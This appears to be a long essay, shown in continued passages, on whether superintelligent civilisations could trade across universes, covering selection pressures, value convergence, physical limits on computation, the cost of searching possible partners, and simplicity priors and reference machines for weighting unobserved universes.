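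The agents don't have to care equally about all universes, though. Suppose the agent in A values a widget in B *d* times as much as one in A. Trading gives it 1,000 widgets in B instead of 100 in A, so it gains if *d* is above one-tenth. An agent that cares less about B could still gain if the difference in efficiency were larger. If B could make widgets a million times more efficiently than A, any *d* above one in a million would be enough.

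*Shock Level 5* describes a more radical worry that nobody can change anything in a large enough multiverse. If you make one choice, near-identical copies of you make every other choice, so everything that could happen still happens. Dai responds by treating all possible worlds as real and interpreting their probabilities as measures of how much one cares about each. On this view, a trade is worthwhile if it improves the worlds one cares about most, even if everything it produces would have existed somewhere anyway.

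### Would natural selection remove the traders?

Ebtekar first objected that agents who spend resources on other universes will lose out to those who don't. For example, if spending 1 per cent of its resources elsewhere makes a lineage grow 1 per cent less in each generation than its rivals, after a thousand generations its size relative to theirs will have shrunk by a factor of about 23,000. Ebtekar argued that getting a partner to make copies of the trader in B wouldn't help, because the trader would still die out in A and then have nothing left to offer.

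Several people replied that selection needs rivals. A superintelligence that controls its entire region and copies itself without errors has no rivals there. It might have some at its borders, but if defence is easier than attack, it will still have resources to spare. Ebtekar had anticipated this reply and thought it highly speculative that any agent could resist selection forever. That doubt is fair for a region with many competing AIs, but much weaker for a civilisation that has settled who is in charge and can preserve its values by design.

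The trader also benefits from being able to choose when to make the spheres. Two universes have no common clock, so a partner has no reason to prefer spheres made early in our universe's history to spheres made late. A civilisation can therefore finish expanding before it makes any. Intending to make them later doesn't put it at a disadvantage during the expansion, but competition doesn't help preserve that intention either.

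A reader of *Universes can specialize* reached Ebtekar's conclusion with an argument borrowed from physics. If all we know about societies is their average reward, the least presumptuous assumption is that a society's probability is proportional to *e* to the power of λ*R*, where *R* is its total reward and λ is a constant. If λ is positive, societies that sacrifice their own reward for other universes are exponentially rare. But the formula describes what to believe when we know almost nothing about how societies develop. It also leaves rewards in other universes out of *R*, which assumes that trades with other universes are worth nothing to the people making them.

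Natural selection is a more serious problem for the survival incentive. Ebtekar described a thought experiment by Samuel Alexander in which Earth has a one-way portal to Paradise. People who go through leave no more descendants on Earth, so after enough generations the people who remain would fear the portal as much as death, even if they could see Paradise on the other side. For the same reason, evolved species might tend not to regard life in another universe as survival, in which case they wouldn't trade for it.

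### If goals vary freely, and if they converge

The sceptic in the original argument thought there would be no incentive to trade, whatever other agents wanted. If intelligent agents can have almost any goal, the net demand for anything we want will be close to zero. If they all end up with the same goals, others are already making what we want, so we don't need to offer them anything in return. Trade would be possible only between these extremes, which the sceptic thought would require somewhere from 10 to 10³⁰ plausible sets of preferences, whereas the intuitive number has quintillions of digits.

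Variety alone doesn't reduce the gains from trade. Suppose there are a million possible goods. Each universe is ten times better at making one of them than at making the rest, and each civilisation wants one, which is unrelated to the one its universe makes best. Nearly all civilisations would then be inefficient at making what they want, so if they all made what their universe is best at instead, there would be about ten times as much of every good. The ratio is about the same with a thousand goods or a trillion, as long as there are many more civilisations than goods.

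Real universes, however, have no single obvious speciality. A civilisation in ours could make countless kinds of object equally well, and if it couldn't tell which ones anybody wanted, it would probably make the wrong ones. So the number of possible goals mainly makes the search harder.

The gains from trade could also cancel out. If one agent wants spheres and another hates them just as much, making a sphere does as much harm as good, and making ten times as many doesn't help. If every goal had an equally common opposite, trade would produce no net gain. That seems unlikely among evolved species. A species that wanted its young to die wouldn't last long, so many more agents should want their offspring to flourish than want the reverse. Equally common opposites are more plausible among AIs whose goals came about by accident.

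Convergence on the same values would eliminate most of the gains from trade. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* describes how believing that the world is enormous made creating more people seem less important than looking after those already alive. Similarly, a civilisation that wants happy beings to exist somewhere has little reason to offer anything in exchange for them if everyone else is already creating them. Oesterheld allows that agents with identical values might still need to coordinate, for example to avoid duplicating each other's work, but they would have no conflict to settle by trade.

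Oesterheld doubts that values converge this far. Decision theory is about how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. If twenty sadists with similar minds play a game in which cooperating gives each of them more hours to torture others, a theory that implies kind people should cooperate implies the same for the sadists. Oesterheld also notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who have both written on decision theory, agree that non-causal considerations are important but have very different values. Two people from one planet are weak evidence about civilisations that have had millions of years to reflect. The sadist argument is better because it doesn't depend on how long anyone reflects.

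There is a middle case. Suppose that each of *n* agents can spend a unit of resources on a private good, worth 1 to that agent alone, or on a shared good, worth *v* to every agent no matter who makes it. If *v* is above 1, they will all make the shared good without any agreement, as the sceptic says. If *v* is below 1, each prefers its private good, but if they all switch to the shared one, each gets *nv* instead of 1. With a thousand agents and a *v* of 0.01, that is 10. They gain from switching whenever *v* is between 1/*n* and 1, a range that widens as the number of agents grows.

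Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes a similar argument about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent cooperates because its choice is evidence about the choices of distant agents. If enough of them share some values, an agent that moves a dollar from simulations of itself to something they all value could have that dollar matched more than 10³⁰ times. The figure assumes that huge numbers of agents make correlated choices. The gain itself only requires goals that partly overlap, which is roughly how human goals relate.

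The wish to survive also avoids the second half of the dilemma. Even if every civilisation in the multiverse wanted to survive, none would bring about our survival by pursuing its own.

### Partners who are easy to find may have little to offer

Trade is most valuable between agents with different goals and different physics, but a civilisation knows least about such agents. An agent in a quantum branch that split from ours yesterday is easy to describe, but it has little to offer us because it lives under the same laws of physics, wants nearly the same things and is already making them.

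Jim Buhler makes a related argument in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023 and published later with a warning that it might no longer represent Buhler's views. Buhler argues that two agents' choices are correlated only if the agents have compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and similar evidence. Even a change of mood could break the correlation. Agents who meet these conditions have usually been shaped by a common history, which will also have given them similar values. A few agents might meet the conditions by coincidence, but their values would be very hard to predict.

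Buhler was writing about humans, who can't run detailed simulations, and about cooperation that depends on correlation. Traders don't need to resemble each other, but A's evidence about possible minds comes from its own universe, so A will still tend to predict agents like itself best.

The conflict is less severe when agents have a common history and different goals. Someone in Ebtekar's thread suggested that civilisations in branches where alignment succeeded might bargain with AIs in branches where it mostly failed, so that humans would survive in a small part of those branches. Suppose one such AI wants only paperclips, the two branches have equal weight and resources, and human satisfaction in each branch is the square root of the share of resources devoted to human purposes. If we give the AI 2 per cent of our branch's resources for paperclips, our satisfaction here falls from 1 to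 about 0.99. If it gives us 1 per cent of its branch's resources in return, our satisfaction there rises from 0 to 0.1. We gain about ten times what we lose, and the AI gets two paperclips for every one it gives up.

We can gain by giving 2 per cent of our branch for 1 per cent of another because the first 1 per cent of a branch is worth much more to us than the last. If we valued every additional unit of resources equally, we would lose by that trade, and no other rate of exchange would benefit both sides if they had the same physics. A partner in a universe with different physical laws could still offer a gain, perhaps a very large one, but we would have no shared history to help us work out what it wants.

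## How many candidates could galaxies of computronium examine?

The most direct way to find a trading partner is to list every kind of agent that might exist, simulate each one, and see what it wants and whether it would trade. This requires only computing power, which galaxies of computronium would have in abundance, and no insight into which agents are likely. We can estimate fairly well from physics how many operations they could perform, but we are much less certain how many it would take to examine one candidate. The number of candidates depends on what counts as one.

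### The energy needed to erase a bit

A computer has to give off some heat whenever it erases a bit. The bit is 0 afterward, but it could have been 0 or 1 before, and that difference can't vanish under the laws of physics. It ends up in something nobody keeps track of, such as the motion of molecules. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out that erasing a bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

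Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the limit as 3.5 × 10¹³ bit operations per erg, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ per joule, at about 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm summer day. At 3 kelvin, slightly above the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the limit is 100 times higher.

The stars of the Milky Way emit about 4 × 10³⁷ watts (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*). Over ten billion years, that adds up to about 10⁵⁵ joules, enough to erase 4 × 10⁷⁷ bits at 3 kelvin.

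Running a computer at 3 kelvin would be awkward because a surface that cold radiates very weakly and absorbs more than half as much heat from space as it emits. To use the Sun's whole output at that temperature, a civilisation would need a radiating shell with a radius of about half a light year. At 300 kelvin, a shell less than twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is would be enough. The choice of temperature changes the number of operations by a factor of 100, which turns out not to matter much.

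### How many galaxies are within reach?

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light sent today could reach only some of the galaxies we can see. Ord calls the region it could reach the affectable universe. This region has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, roughly one in twenty of those in the observable universe, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* similarly estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

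Spacecraft are slower than light, so they can reach fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, designed probes that would each deliver a 30-gram self-replicating machine. A probe that brakes with nuclear fission could travel at 50 per cent of the speed of light, one that uses fusion at 80 per cent, and one that uses antimatter at 99 per cent. The LessWrong page *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours* gives their counts of reachable galaxies as 116 million at 50 per cent, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. Launching the whole project would take about as much energy as the Sun gives out in six hours.

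A civilisation would also have little need to hurry. By Ord's figures, it would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached if it waited a million years before setting out, and about 20 per cent if it waited a billion.

The stars in the affectable universe together give out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. This is only a billion times the Milky Way's output, because most of the 20 billion galaxies are much smaller than ours. Over ten billion years, the stars would give out about 10⁶⁴ joules, enough to erase 4 × 10⁸⁶ bits at 3 kelvin or 4 × 10⁸⁴ at 300 kelvin.

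The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar number by a slightly different method in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined surrounding each reachable star with solar collectors and using the power to run tiny mechanical computers close to Landauer's limit. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the total as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, and Bostrom thought the true number was probably much larger.

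These operations would take place in billions of separate galaxies, which makes it hard to combine the results. The sceptic in the original argument held that a trader has to average a deal's value over every agent who might respond to it, which requires having all the results in one place. But a probe that goes more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe can never report back. Only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough to send results back, so pooling the results would exclude about nine-tenths of the civilisation's galaxies. If the civilisation only wanted to find some partner, the computers in each galaxy could search their own part of the list and act on what they found.

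### Could a better computer do far more?

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer doesn't have to erase them. Flipping a bit loses no information, since flipping it again restores the original. The operation AND loses information because it turns two bits into one, but *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 1999) describes a reversible three-bit operation that can compute AND. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. A searcher could simulate a candidate, record a one-bit verdict, and then run the simulation in reverse to clear the memory without erasing anything.

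Quantum mechanics still limits how fast a computer can run. Each operation moves the computer from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it, and the minimum time this takes is shorter the more energy the computer has. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter, with all its mass available as energy, could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This limit is the same whether a few parts work fast or many work slowly.

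At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could carry out all 10⁸⁵ of Bostrom's operations in about a century. So the constraint, if there is one, is heat removal rather than speed. But Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach these limits. The machine would have to convert its own mass into usable energy and control every particle, and real computers make errors. Correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong, which again takes energy.

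A civilisation could also wait for the universe to get colder. The energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature, and the background temperature falls as space expands. In about 500 billion years it will be a trillionth of what it is now, so a joule will erase a trillion times as many bits. After about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will level off at around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a joule will erase roughly 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today.

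Ord treats this as an upper bound. It may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures, and every erasure would warm the machine, which would then take a very long time to cool. Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned whether waiting is useful. The civilisation would also have to store its energy for over a trillion years instead of letting stars radiate it away. Each gravitationally bound group of galaxies would lose contact with all the others after about 150 billion years, before the wait was over.

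Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived a much higher ceiling of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ operations from the universe's accelerating expansion. Lloyd's limit gives a similar figure. At that limit, the entire mass-energy of the affectable universe, which Ord estimates at about 10⁵³ kilograms, would perform about 10¹²¹ operations in ten billion years. Most of that mass-energy is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use.

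The commenter who made the claim about superintelligences also argued that if our universe never ends, we effectively have infinite computing power. This doesn't follow on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe lasts forever but the temperature stops falling and nothing can keep growing forever while its parts stay in contact. Freeman Dyson described a way to get an infinite amount of computation from a finite store of energy, but it needs structures that grow without bound. Ord thinks Dyson's method might just work if dark energy weakens enough for the expansion to stop accelerating. The measurements Ord relied on favoured the standard model without excluding the alternatives.

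### What would it cost to examine one candidate?

A civilisation can't simulate a superintelligence as powerful as itself billions of times over. Someone in Ebtekar's thread suggested that it doesn't need to, because a civilisation's values probably stop changing once it has built superintelligence. A searcher could then simulate only the history up to that point and work out what the resulting superintelligence would want.

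Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* estimated that simulating all the thinking humans have ever done would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. *Superintelligence 8* suggests a somewhat higher figure. It equates the 10⁸⁵ operations with 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, or 10²⁷ operations per life. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so emulating a full century for each of them would take 10³⁸ operations.

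All these figures cover only the simulation of people's brains. They leave out weather, crops and germs, although a simulation could probably treat most of these roughly. They also assume that the searcher already knows what the species is like. If it doesn't, it may have to simulate the species' evolution too. Suppose a planet has 10²⁵ animal neurons at any one time, evolution takes a billion years, and simulating a neuron takes 1,000 operations per second. The total is then 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. A much more detailed neuron model, at 10¹⁰ operations per second, would raise it to 3 × 10⁵¹.

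Even that assumes evolution produces a civilisation on every simulated planet. If it did so on only one in a billion, finding a civilisation to examine would take a billion times as much computation on average.

### Turning operations into bits

With 10⁸⁵ operations available and 10³⁶ needed for each history, a civilisation could simulate 10⁴⁹ histories, or about 2¹⁶³. That is only enough to cover 163 yes-or-no questions about a possible partner, such as whether its ancestors lived in water or whether they laid eggs, if every combination of answers is possible and each needs its own simulation. One more question would double the computing required.

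DNA carries two bits per letter, so 163 bits is about 82 letters. Most genes are far longer, so the civilisation couldn't work through every possible version of one ordinary gene and see what history followed from each, even using all the starlight it could ever reach.

The next table divides the same 10⁸⁵ operations by different costs per candidate.

| What the civilisation runs for each candidate | Operations | Candidates | Bits |
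|---|---|---|---|
| A single operation | 1 | 10⁸⁵ | 282 |
| One human life of 100 years | 10²⁷ | 10⁵⁸ | 193 |
| All human thought, low estimate | 10³³ | 10⁵² | 173 |
| All human thought, high estimate | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁹ | 163 |
| A billion years of evolution, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ | 135 |
| A billion years of evolution, detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10³³ | 111 |

The number of operations needed to examine a candidate varies by a factor of more than 10⁵¹, but the number of bits only varies between 111 and 282. Disagreements about how much computing there will be also have a relatively small effect on the number of bits. A billion times more computing adds 30 bits, and reaching 20 billion galaxies instead of 116 million adds about 7. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* allows for about 4 × 10²⁰ stars and 10⁴² operations per second for each. Over ten billion years, that gives 100,000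 times fewer operations than Bostrom's total, which reduces the number of bits by about 16. If alien neighbours took all but a thousandth of the galaxies, as one of Bostrom's readers was willing to suppose, the reduction would be 10 bits.

The larger gains don't extend the search much either. Using all the mass-energy in the affectable universe instead of just the starlight would add about 20 bits, and waiting for the coldest possible universe would add 100. At Krauss and Starkman's ceiling, with 10³⁶ operations per history, the civilisation could cover 279 bits. Reversible computing could make the energy needed per candidate very small, but a computer running at 3 kelvin on all the reachable starlight would cover 288 bits if it still erased one bit per candidate.

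### More agents than atoms

The sceptic argued that there are more possible agents than atom-femtoseconds in the universe, so a civilisation that devoted even one atom for one femtosecond to a particular agent would be giving it far too much attention. A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and is 13.8 billion years old, or 4 × 10³² femtoseconds, so it has had about 4 × 10¹¹² atom-femtoseconds so far.

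Even short programs are numerous enough to exceed this number. There are 2³⁷⁵ strings of 375 bits, or about 8 × 10¹¹², and 375 bits is about as long as 47 characters of ordinary text. Most of these strings would do nothing interesting if run as programs, and very few would count as agents. But even if only one in a billion strings were an agent, there would be as many agents among the strings of 405 bits, or about 51 characters, as there are strings of 375 bits.

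So the sceptic's arithmetic is correct, and even cautious. Programs of 163 and 288 bits are both far too short to describe a civilisation fully. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, as a reasonable figure for the connections in one human brain. The sceptic guessed that there are at least 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ possible sets of preferences, and picking out one of those takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ bits, as many as for the connections in 40,000 brains.

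But counting programs exaggerates the number of agents that a trader needs to tell apart. Many programs do exactly the same thing, and many more differ only in ways that don't affect a trade. If a million species would all accept granite spheres on the same terms, a trader doesn't need to know which of them it is dealing with. The sceptic's figure for preferences is more relevant, but it still counts every slight difference in what agents want.

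The complaint about attention is weaker than the counting, because a searcher need not divide its time in proportion to how common each kind of agent is. Another commenter on LessWrong imagined partners who make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less of all civilisations, and pointed out that this fraction of a civilisation's computing power is practically nothing. It would be 10⁻¹⁵ of a single operation out of Bostrom's 10⁸⁵, and even with Krauss and Starkman's ceiling it would allow only about seven minutes of one person's thinking. But a searcher can spend a million years on one rare kind if it has a good reason to pick that one. Whether a deal with such a rare partner is worth making is a separate question, which depends on how much weight each kind of agent deserves, and the sceptic counts them all equally.

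### Programs that nobody can predict

Going through a list of programs has a further problem, which more computing power can't solve. No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would cooperate. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Alan Turing used this kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to essentially every question about what programs compute.

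A searcher could run each program up to a time limit, but it wouldn't know which of the programs it stopped were about to do something important. One known machine with six internal states, which takes fewer than 60 bits to describe, eventually stops, but only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. No civilisation in our universe could run it to the end, so 10³⁶ operations per candidate can't be right for every short program.

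This is less of a problem for trade than it may seem. The theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but a trader may still be able to understand particular ones. People routinely write software whose behaviour they can prove things about. A trader can also ignore the programs it fails to understand. FairBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, does this when the length of its proofs is limited, though it may miss some willing partners.

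The program that does the opposite of what is predicted of it is built to defeat predictors, so it gives up trading with anyone who relies on them. Civilisations that want to trade would instead keep their trading decisions simple. But this simplicity only helps once the searcher has a description of them, and knowing how an agent decides on trades doesn't reveal whether it wants spheres.

### When the list is short enough

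The sceptic thought trade might be possible only if there were no more than about 10³⁰ plausible sets of preferences. A civilisation could easily search that many. Running one history for each set would take 10⁶⁶ operations, which a single star like the Sun could power in a little over two billion years if the computers ran at 3 kelvin. With all of Bostrom's 10⁸⁵ operations, the civilisation could run 10¹⁹ different histories for every set.

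The sceptic called this case "an extraordinarily specific set of circumstances", and also doubted whether anyone in it would gain from trading. The case does show how little galaxies add to the search. Over ten billion years, one star could cover about 102 bits of possibilities, the Milky Way 138, and every star within reach 168. Using 10²⁰ times as much starlight as one star provides therefore adds only 66 bits. Galaxies make a difference only if the list of plausible partners is between about 102 and 168 bits long. One star would be enough to search a list of 100 bits, and all the stars within reach would be too few for a list of 400.

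Searching every possible agent is therefore hopeless, and the size of the computer is a poor reason to believe that superintelligences would find partners. The commenter's better argument was that a civilisation could narrow the list before it starts searching. This is not absurd, since computers play chess far better than people do while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games, which Claude Shannon estimated at about 10¹²⁰.

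A chess program, though, can learn which moves are worth considering by playing millions of games and seeing which ones it wins. A civilisation looking for partners in other universes never finds out whether any of its guesses was right, so it would have to choose between candidates using theory and what it can see in its own universe.

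## How much weight should each unobserved universe get?

The number of candidates determines how long a complete search would take, but not how much a partial search would miss. A civilisation that had examined one possible agent in a trillion might have covered nearly everything that matters or almost nothing, depending on how much weight each agent gets. The sceptic in the original argument weighted them all equally, which is impossible with an infinite list because equal weights add up to either zero or infinity.

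### Shorter descriptions get larger weights

The usual proposal is a *simplicity prior*, which gives a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ to a hypothesis that takes *n* bits to describe. A prior is the weight a hypothesis has before any evidence comes in. Ray Solomonoff proposed this approach in 1964, predicting the future by considering every computer program that reproduces what one has seen so far and giving more weight to the shorter ones. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, illustrates the appeal with the sunrise. Our evidence fits the theory that the sun will rise every day and the theory that it will stop rising on a particular future date equally well. The second theory needs a longer program because it has to include the date.

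Suppose one universe takes 20 bits to describe and another takes 50. The first gets a weight of about one in a million and the second about one in a quadrillion, so the first counts for about a billion times as much. If both take the same effort to examine, a civilisation should start with the 20-bit universe unless it expects to gain a billion times more from trade with the 50-bit one.

Universes with long descriptions can still matter. There may be up to a billion times as many 50-bit universes as 20-bit ones, so together the 50-bit ones could carry about as much weight. But a civilisation can only take account of them as a group if it finds something they have in common.

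A universe with a short description can still take a lot of computation to simulate. The estimate that a civilisation could cover 163 bits of possibilities assumed 10³⁶ operations for each, and simulating a universe as large as ours would take far more. The searcher would have to work out from a universe's laws what sort of life they allow, without simulating the whole universe.

Specifying where in a universe an agent lives takes further bits. Picking out a random star among 10²² takes about 73 bits. If those bits count too, a civilisation gets more weight if its location is easy to specify, and it could raise its weight by building something conspicuous. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi worries that this could lead to a race to build obelisks.

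The prior covers only what a computer program could produce, so it also gives no weight to a universe containing a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Matolcsi repeats Wei Dai's old question of whether, if trustworthy aliens told us they had such a device, we should be certain that they were wrong.

### A different computer gives different weights

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A simplicity prior therefore needs a *reference machine*, a universal computer whose programs serve as the descriptions. A universal computer can simulate any other computer, given a suitable interpreter.

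The standard defence is the *invariance theorem*. Let K_U(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x* on machine U, and K_V(*x*) the same for machine V. There is then a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

K_U(*x*) ≤ K_V(*x*) + *c*.

The proof is to put an interpreter for V's language in front of V's shortest program for *x*, which gives a program for *x* that runs on U. So *c* is at most the length of the interpreter, whatever *x* is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages Lisp and Python, and adds that the constant may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough.

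The choice of machine matters a great deal for a search of 163 bits. If switching machines can change a universe's description length by 16 bits in either direction, the 20-bit universe could go to 36 bits and the 50-bit one to 34, which would reverse their order. An interpreter of about 20 characters would use up all 163 bits. A universe near the top of the list on one machine could then be out of reach on another.

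Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, considered a pair of computers whose interpreters take up about 12 gigabytes (10¹¹ bits), much more than any practical interpreter they knew of. They could still ignore this amount because they were measuring the entropy of large physical systems, where 10¹¹ bits is tiny. But it is about 600 million times the search budget. The theorem only sets a maximum, so two sensible machines might disagree by much less, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

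Matolcsi makes a similar complaint about ordinary predictions. On some contrived machine, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program. Different machines' predictions converge given unlimited evidence, but someone deciding whether to open the door to that room has only a limited amount. A civilisation has no observations of universes it can't reach, so more data won't make different machines' weights for those universes converge.

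*Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts as predictions only claims that hold for every choice of machine, so numerical probabilities hold only up to a constant factor. That rule is reasonable for theorems, but a searcher can't use it to rank a finite list of universes, because some machine produces any given order. The choice of machine matters for actions too. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that acts on a simplicity prior. They knew of no invariance theorem for AIXI, and found that an unlucky choice of machine can make it misbehave drastically.

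### Is there a natural machine?

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes a machine that seems rigged to favour a particular string of a million coin tosses. It prints the string if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it passes the rest to an ordinary computer. The machine is still universal, but it gives the string a weight of more than one half, while the ordinary computer gives it about 2 to the power of −1,000,000.

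Müller looked for a principle that would count against the rigged machine. The rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, whereas the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. So Müller imagined a random walk in which each computer, fed random bits, turns into whichever computer those bits make it imitate. The share of time the walk spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer was.

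The walk never settles down. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal computers, each of which very probably imitates the next, and a walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28 per cent chance of following it forever. Restricting the walk to a smaller set of computers can fix this, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller concluded that every such attempt must fail, because somebody always has to decide which string stands for which object, and renaming the objects changes which of them are simple. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues for Solomonoff's method but also treats the choice of machine as an open problem.

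Ebtekar and Hutter suggest that the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. They picture a computer with a microscopic control head moving along a tape. A head that small has no room for a million hidden bits, which rules out Müller's rigged machine. They hope to make the argument rigorous.

In the post that started the discussion of superintelligences, Ebtekar used this idea to argue against multiverse trade. If our laws of physics select the reference machine, other laws might select a different one, and we would have no grounds for applying ours to universes where those laws hold. Ebtekar was also working on a defence of Solomonoff's method, but only on the grounds that it predicts better than other methods. Beliefs about universes we will never observe don't help us predict anything, so the defence wouldn't extend to them.

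Many Bayesians would reach the same conclusion without the physics. They hold that inductive reasoning is justified only relative to its starting assumptions, and that in that sense there is no universal prior. Sterkenburg (2026) calls this the Bayesian establishment view in *Solomonoff induction*.

### Rewards that cancel

Without objective weights, it is hard to answer Ebtekar's objection that for every universe that rewards an act, another rewards its opposite. Suppose that A loses 1 unit of value by making granite spheres. Agents in B would respond by making something worth 10 units to A, and agents in C by destroying something worth 10. If A gives its own universe a weight of 1 and the others weights of *b* and *c*, the net value of the spheres to A is 10(*b* − *c*) − 1. A gains only if *b* exceeds *c* by more than 0.1. If the two are equal, A loses 1 unit.

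Simplicity sometimes breaks the tie between B and C. If C is B with an extra 10-bit instruction to reverse the response, it has about a thousandth of B's weight and hardly matters. But if a single bit decides the response, with 0 for reward and 1 for punishment, the two descriptions are equally long and the responses cancel exactly. On a different machine, B might need the extra instruction instead.

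A stronger reason to expect more rewards than punishments is that agents who reward sphere-making get spheres by doing so, while punishing it wastes resources unless the agent dislikes spheres. So if most of the weight is on agents that pursue goals, and more of those agents want spheres than dislike them, the rewards and punishments won't cancel out.

Some possible universes offer no motive to reason from. A commenter on Dai's post about probabilities imagined worlds where you get what you want in proportion to how much of your skin is covered in red body paint. There are presumably just as many worlds that reward blue paint or bare skin. We have no reason to favour any of these, so we can ignore them all.

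Another LessWrong commenter saw the same flaw here as in Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that we should believe in God, even if God's existence is unlikely, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The many-gods objection is that there might also be gods who punish that belief. Similarly, the commenter suspected that for every trading partner someone describes, there are any number of rivals who want something different.

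But Pascal's infinite reward makes the relative likelihood of the gods irrelevant, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. The gains from trade in the earlier examples are finite, so a trader should favour a partner with a thousand times the weight of its rivals. A trader can also divide its resources among several partners, whereas jealous gods wouldn't accept divided worship. The objection applies fully only where a civilisation can't tell which partner has more weight. Without an agreed reference machine, that may be true across most of Tegmark's multiverse of mathematical structures.

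### Weights as preferences

Perhaps the weights can express values instead of facts. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four things that weights on possible worlds might mean. In the first, only one world is real, and the weights are our beliefs about which one. In the second, all of them are real, and the weights are our beliefs about which one we are in. In the third, some worlds are more real than others, and the weights describe how real each one is. In the fourth, all of them are real, and the weights express how much we care about each. Every version requires an arbitrary choice, but Dai leans towards the fourth because we are allowed to have arbitrary values.

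It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they care more about a universe or think it has more measure. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, describes two universes with measures of 0.9 and 0.1 that are identical until an experiment comes out differently in each. Someone offers you an even bet of $10 on the result in the first universe. By the standard calculation, the bet is worth $8. But if you cared nine times as much about a dollar in the second universe, you would be indifferent to the bet, just like someone who cared equally about both universes and thought they had equal measure.

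One of Dai's readers asked why, in that case, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied by asking whether someone who became convinced that all worlds are real would put all their money into lottery tickets. If they wouldn't, they probably already care more about simple worlds.

Matolcsi doubts that simplicity deserves so much weight, and gives only 0.1 per cent of the initial weight to distributions that favour mathematically simple worlds. The rest goes to others, such as one that favours the most dramatic worlds. But our world looks simple, and it is very hard to know how our actions could help the dramatic ones. Given this, Matolcsi estimates that about 99 per cent of the influence of our decisions is on the simple worlds, but admits that the numbers are more or less made up.

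*PSA* (2026), a LessWrong post about the choice of measure, argues that this approach is unmotivated, because what we should expect to happen shouldn't depend entirely on what we want. The approach has an advantage for trade, though, because a civilisation can't be mistaken about how much it cares about each universe, so it doesn't need to discover the correct reference machine.

The traders don't have to agree on the weights, either. One commenter on *The Solomonoff prior is malign is a special case of a simpler argument* accepted that we choose a prior over worlds much as we choose our ethics, and can later bargain with beings who have chosen differently. Different weights could even create gains from trade. Suppose A and B are equally good at making everything, but each cares three times as much about goods in the other's universe as about goods in its own. If each makes what the other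 wants, both get three times the value they would get by making what they want themselves. But civilisations seem more likely to favour universes like their own, which would reduce the gains. Each trader would also have to work out its partner's weights from a distance.

### Weights from physics

A commenter in Ebtekar's thread was happy to use a reference machine based on our own physics. This would favour trade with "nearby" universes, about which we also know more. They accepted that our trades wouldn't be based on the true distribution, if there is one, but argued that if a superintelligence here can't work out that distribution, many agents elsewhere presumably can't either.

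This is a good answer for universes with laws like ours. Civilisations there would have the same reasons to choose the same machine, so they could arrive at similar weights without communicating. It doesn't help with universes that have very different laws. Ebtekar's objection still applies to those, and some of the largest gains from trade would be there.

Physics supplies the weights for quantum branches, so they don't need a reference machine. Each possible result of a measurement has a number called an amplitude, and by the Born rule the result's weight is the square of the amplitude's size. A commenter on *PSA* gave the example of rotating a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, and then measuring it. Depending on the angle, the two results might have weights of 90 and 10 per cent, so it would be a mistake to count them as two equal worlds.

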